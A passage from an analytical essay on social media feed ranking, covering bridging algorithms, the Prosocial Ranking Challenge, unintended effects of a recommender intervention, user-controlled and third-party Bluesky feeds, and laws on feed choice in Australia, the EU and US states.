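The bridging ranking and the ranking designed for accuracy both beat the personalised engagement feed in the first row, which is the closest of the five to a commercial feed. Users rated the engagement feed the most insightful, yet it left them further apart and less accurate than any other. But bridging did worse than random posts, and showing everybody the most-voted posts produced far better forecasts than the ranking designed for accuracy. The engagement feed's problem seems to be less that it counts votes than that it counts only those from the reader's own side.

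The bridging formula may have been part of the problem. It chose the posts whose upvotes divided most evenly between liberals and conservatives, so a dull post that 2% of each side liked would count as perfectly balanced. Multiplying the two sides' upvote rates would instead give that post a score of only 0.0004. The accuracy results also depend on how three events turned out in July 2023, and a feed that happened to push people towards the right answer would appear to improve their accuracy. The comparisons come from resampling about 200 people per condition, which doesn't show how much the percentages might change with new participants.

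### When the system learns from the fix

While these experiments changed what people saw, the platforms' software kept learning from how people reacted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how this learning can defeat a well-meant change. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record videos urging viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its recommender gave these videos a small bonus for a random tenth of users, until each user had received one of them.

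During the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues think the app had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. The reminders gave it new evidence of that interest, and it adjusted their feeds. Afterward, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was about 4% higher than in the control group's, and the share of book videos was about 2% lower, although the campaign had promoted neither subject. The biggest gains were in categories that people who like celebrity videos also tend to watch.

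Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign raised use, but why it did so is less certain because the researchers couldn't see how the recommender changed internally. The effect is also puzzlingly large. Only about 16 in every 100 treated users received a reminder because of the bonus, so one short video would have to have nearly doubled their late-night use to produce the average effect. Another platform should repeat the test before anyone relies on that figure.

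A platform could run into the same trouble by adding a new goal while the rest of its software still learns from watch time. If it boosts calm posts about the water supply, for instance, the software may learn which of those posts people watch longest and show more like them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, long enough to catch some of these effects, but a two-week trial could miss them.

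### Who picks the values?

Ranking for engagement also involves choices, but a platform that deliberately tries to change how citizens feel about each other claims more power, and it has to decide which feelings count. *Bridging Systems* cites a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for political violence. Whether that is an improvement depends on which effect matters more.

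Bridging can also promote shared prejudice. If 60% of each side like a post attacking an unpopular minority, the post scores 0.36 and ranks above the shared post in the first example. Bridging can push accurate reporting down the feed, too. Suppose the mayor's party insists that the water is safe, so 80% of one side approve of the reporter's story but only 10% of the other side do. The story would score 0.08 and rank below a puppy video that 70% of each side like, which would score 0.49.

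Writing for Nieman Lab, Thorburn and Ovadya ask whether bridging might amplify mainstream views at the expense of minorities. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) offers a partial remedy for public consultations. It adds proportional representation rules, so a smaller group gets some of the places even if nobody else agrees with it. Some critics reject the goal itself, including in Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. One argument is that bitter conflict has sometimes driven social change, and a calmer feed could protect those who benefit from the status quo.

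### Can people game it?

Suppose each side has 1,000 voters, and supporters of the one-sided post want it to outrank the shared one. If posts are ranked by likes, the one-sided post starts with 950 to the shared post's 1,000, so 51 fake accounts are enough. If posts are ranked by the product of the two sides' approval rates, the fake accounts have to pass as members of side B, and it takes 316 of them to raise that side's approval from 5% to the roughly 28% needed. If software infers sides from past votes, each fake account first has to vote like a member of side B for a while.

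Bridging is therefore harder to manipulate than a count of likes, but it gives each side something close to a veto. Side B's members can keep a story about their own mayor from ranking well just by withholding approval, without any fake accounts.

Writers might also be deliberately vague, hoping that each side will read its own view into a post. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* is mildly reassuring. It analysed four consultations on Polis, where people vote on one another's short statements, and found that ambiguous statements were no better at winning support from both sides. Pleasant, trivial posts, such as those about puppies, are a likelier problem because nothing stops publishers from posting more of them.

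### Would a platform give up the revenue?

In the earlier advertising example, which used invented prices, a minute of use earned 0.4 cents. At that rate, losing 0.37 minutes a day would cost Facebook about 54 cents per user per year. Across 3 billion users that is $1.6 billion, or 1% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024. A company could afford this, but most managers would be reluctant to justify it to shareholders. Hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by about 9%, a loss that would be much harder to accept.

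X might gain from these rankers, since most of them raised the time users spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. Their evidence supports this for one platform out of three, on desktop computers. *Bridging Systems* suggests that bridging might also reduce the cost of moderation and keep users for longer, but predicts that it will be hardest to maintain where platforms compete fiercely for attention. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who co-wrote the Copenhagen study, similarly notes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that a better algorithm is of little value if users leave.

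Platforms have adopted bridging where little money is at stake. X uses it for Community Notes, and Meta has used approval from different groups as one signal in ranking comments. Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps.

### Editorial judgement in code

Building the Challenge's rankers involved many decisions like those an editor makes. The team behind Challenging Stereotypes labelled posts by hand to decide how much outrage, pessimism or frivolity was too much, then set a cut-off for each. Add News drew a quarter of its posts from outlets on the left, half from moderate ones and a quarter from the right. After the election, Diverse Approval stopped inserting posts more than a day old because they would look out of date.

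A week later they also began to exclude city and state politics from the posts they inserted, to focus on matters of national interest. That rule was sensible for a study of national polarization but would have been bad for the city with the unsafe water. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues, so a resident could have lost the reporter's story from her feed and seen a post about Congress instead. The national-interest rule, like X's limit on several posts by one author, made no exception for emergencies.

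Written rules are easier to dispute than an editor's instincts. The Challenge published its cut-offs, its instructions to the language model and the dates of its changes, so a resident who no longer saw the water story could find out which rule was responsible and argue against it.

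## Should users or the law decide who filters?

Users who dislike a ranking rule can do little by arguing if only the platform can change it. They could instead tell the platform's software what to show them, or subscribe to a feed someone else built. Governments can also require platforms to offer a different feed.

### Telling the feed what you want

Instagram began testing a tool called Your Algorithm on its Reels videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. The tool starts with a list of topics inferred from a user's activity, and the user can then change the list (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Facebook's version, which Meta announced on 13 October 2026, also lets people describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. According to Trattner, a language model interprets what they write, and the recommendations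 can change within the same session.

Typing a request is easier than working through menus, so platforms can now collect far more stated preferences than they got from surveys. But Meta combines these requests with the signals it already uses, and Trattner asks what happens when a request conflicts with the user's later behaviour.

His example was a woman who read about a serious illness while a friend waited for test results. If she now writes that she wants no more videos about it, software that treats this as one more signal might subtract 0.3 from the score of every such video. One that would have scored 0.6 drops to 0.3, and videos scoring 0.4 take its place. A week later she watches a video about the illness because a colleague sent it. The software raises its prediction to 0.75, the score after the subtraction becomes 0.45, and the topic returns to her feed. A rule that excluded the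 topic would keep it out regardless of what she watched.

In the model of the two selves, people write instructions on reflection and often watch on impulse, so an instruction is of little use to them if enough watching can cancel it. But a rule that someone set and forgot could hide things she would now like to see. Trattner would let a request to "show less" adapt over time, but would keep a pause or removal in place for its stated period unless the user deliberately changed it. Existing tools don't go that far. TikTok's topic controls show users less of a subject without eliminating it, and after a reset Instagram starts personalising again from whatever the user does next.

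Many people never use such controls. Zhou and colleagues point out that many users don't know what options they have, and that those who do must keep adjusting them as their interests change. That is a lot of work for someone using an app to relax.

### Subscribing to somebody else's feed

Bluesky, which has more than 45 million users, lets people filter posts for one another. Posts are public and travel over an open protocol, so anyone can run a program that picks posts by some rule and publish the result as a feed. Other users can pin that feed in the app alongside Bluesky's own. Researchers call such independent services middleware because they sit between the platform and the reader.

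In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a study of the people who build these feeds. They interviewed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and collected data on 88,302 feeds.

Most of the interviewed creators select posts by keyword, using free outside tools such as SkyFeed and Graze. A nature feed might collect every post with a certain hashtag or emoji. Some creators use a list of approved accounts instead, as one news feed does for verified news organisations. Another feed lets any reader add a post by replying to it with a particular word. Three creators wrote their own software, and one of them has had to serve a million people at once during major events.

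Selecting posts by rule takes almost no effort, so a feed can survive with an audience far too small to justify reading everything by hand. Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had liked a feed as its subscribers, and 44% of feeds had none. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

Some feed creators "set it and forget it", while others welcome newcomers, block spammers and decide borderline cases. One sent thousands of messages to tell fans of a game that feeds existed, and admitted that this wasn't sustainable. Creators seldom hear from readers because the app gives readers no direct way to contact them through the feed.

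Someone also has to pay for the servers that host feeds. One tool hosts thousands of feeds, and its developer covered most of the bill with donations from about 150 supporters until traffic surged around the US elections. Bluesky once contributed $1,000, which lasted a couple of months.

One of the largest news feeds on Bluesky earns money from advertisements, which make up about 2% of its posts. Its creator estimates that they brought in $2,000 to $3,000 over the past year, about half of which went to projects that develop Bluesky's protocol. Even if none of it had been donated, $2,500 would pay for less than two and a half hours' work a week at $20 an hour.

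So far, custom feeds have revived curation as a hobby and added to the unpaid work. One creator explained that charging is hard because, if a feed only matches hashtags, other people will build the same feed without advertisements. Some creators object to profiting from other people's artwork, while another thinks whoever maintains a feed has a right to "a couple of bucks".

These volunteers have one advantage over Reddit's moderators, because each creator controls the feed's rule and Bluesky can't hand it to a replacement. Bluesky still has other kinds of power. In 2024 its servers held 98.9% of users' data. The app does little to help people find custom feeds, and one creator complained that new users see the same top feeds as two years ago. Bluesky's Discover feed learns from clicks and views, although the company has begun to share such data with outside developers.

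People still like recommendation when they can choose their feed. A personalised feed called "For You" became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky as Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper. Users may object less to personal ranking than to the goals that commercial platforms set for it.

### What the law requires

Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). According to the official release, *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or the accounts they follow. This is milder than the switch to chronological defaults that Hutchinson described in September.

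Campaigners wanted feeds to be chronological unless users opted in to ranking. Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, had ruled out this default. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reported that most experts would have preferred the opt-in approach.

The Australian Government's September draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), leaves the details to later rules. It lets the minister require specified services to provide "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends, but that clause doesn't mention chronological order. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the government is still consulting on the rules and has not settled how posts from followed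 accounts will be ordered. The duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition, so platforms may not have to offer the choice before late 2027.

A company that breaches the duty can face a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Meta, 5% of 2024 advertising revenue alone would be about US$8 billion. The Australian opposition argued that such penalties could encourage platforms to restrict lawful speech.

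Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommender systems' main parameters and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 adds that the very largest platforms must offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. That option needn't be chronological. In 2023 TikTok announced that its version would show videos popular locally and around the world.

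American states have concentrated on children. California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor a feed ranked using personal data. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law, and New York's attorney general proposed the detailed rules that New York's law depends on.

| Place | Who gets the protection | What platforms have to do |
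|---|---|---|
| Australia | Users over 16 | Ask which default feed they want, once the rules are made |
| European Union | Users of the largest platforms | Offer an option without profiling |
| California, New York | Minors | Get a parent's consent for feeds ranked using personal data |

None of these laws requires chronological order, so X could argue that its engagement-ranked "Following" tab already shows Australians "the friends and creators they choose to follow". That feed would still reward posts that provoke a reaction.

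### Would chronological defaults help?

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, warned of a duller app and lost reach for creators. He also predicted that brands' posts would overwhelm users, according to a Guardian report that Hutchinson links to. That could happen in a strictly chronological feed. If someone follows 100 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post ten times a day, she gets about 14 posts a day from friends and 50 from brands. Platforms could prevent this without predicting anyone's behaviour, by limiting how many posts each account can place in the feed. Mosseri's objections are also weaker against a law that lets everyone keep the ranked feed.

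Engagement would probably fall among people who switched, as it did in the experiment by Guess and colleagues. Hutchinson asks whether this is bad for anyone except the platforms. It may be good for users if they would have regretted the lost minutes, but some of that time would go to other apps, as it did when people deactivated Facebook. A rule that covers every large platform should reduce that shift.

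A chronological feed filters for quality only through the user's choice of accounts and the platform's moderation. In the same experiment, untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of Facebook's chronological feed than of its algorithmic one. Platforms could still remove or demote posts that break their rules, but most misleading posts probably don't.

Switching also wouldn't undo what a ranked feed has already done. An Australian who opts out next year will still see accounts she followed on the software's recommendation, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest happened on X. Platforms could show her which accounts those are and ask which she wants to keep, although the government's announcement doesn't require this.

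The platform will also still have a profile of her. An academic quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* warns that a platform keeps collecting data about people who turn off recommendations, so it can rebuild their profiles as soon as they turn recommendations back on. The academic thinks a safer default matters far more than a button that most people will never find. Australia's notification should deal with part of this problem, because people won't have to find the setting, but it will work only if the app saves their answer for the next time they open it.

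The Rundown's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* concludes that the best immediate reason for the law is to give users more control, since nobody has established that feed choice reduces addiction or exposure to harmful content. That seems right, because control is worth something in itself, but a government that promises safer feeds will need better evidence.

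### A guaranteed audience

These laws and tools all serve people who read feeds, whereas the philosopher Étienne Brown starts from the people who post. He argues that citizens are political equals only if they have an equal opportunity to influence decisions, and that having an audience is part of that opportunity. On social media, a speaker's audience depends partly on money, free time and digital skills. A platform can't tell whether people are ignored because they lack these or because they are dull, so Brown would give everyone the benefit of the doubt.

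Brown proposes "recommendation floors". In his example, the typical account's political posts together get fewer than 500 views a week. The platform would guarantee 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week, or 5,000 in all. It would choose the viewers by place and interest, so a post about bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people there who care about urban planning. Only verified individuals would qualify, and posts that broke the platform's rules would get no guaranteed views. Brown also considers a cap on reach, but worries that it could stop a video of police brutality from spreading.

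Every guaranteed view uses some of another person's attention. In the earlier advertising example, a user saw 160 posts a day. This is how many of them the floors would take up, ignoring views the posts would have got anyway:

| Share of users who use their full allowance | Guaranteed posts each user sees per day | Share of her feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 4% |
| 5% | 36 | 22% |
| 10% | 71 | 45% |
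| 25% | 179 | 112% |

The proposal is therefore workable only if few people take it up, though Brown wants more people to take part. He answers the objections that equalising reach would take away users' control over what they see and that floors would unduly constrain business. Both objections seem minor at a take-up of 1% but serious at 10%.

Floors would also favour organised groups. Verification stops one person from running a hundred accounts, but the water utility could still ask 200 employees to post that the water is safe, and together they would get a million guaranteed views a week.

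Another objection comes from property rights. The philosophers Cohen and Cohen compare platforms to shopping malls, whose owners can decide what political activity to allow inside. Brown replies that owners have less right to exclude people from places that serve a public function. A homeowner can choose her guests for any reason, but a café owner can't turn customers away because of their race. Cohen and Cohen answer that speakers have no claim on a particular platform if they can use another. Brown accepts this but says it depends on how easily they can use the other one.

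In the United States, a law imposing floors could also conflict with the free-speech ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Courts might allow floors in feeds that rank only by users' behaviour if they read the ruling as narrowly as EPIC does.

A smaller version would take much less of people's attention. If a platform guaranteed each person 100 views a week from people in the same city, and 10% of residents used it, everyone would see one or two extra posts a day. The retired chemist could then reach 100 neighbours with her explanation of the water results, even if she had no followers, and the platform could measure how many of them read it.
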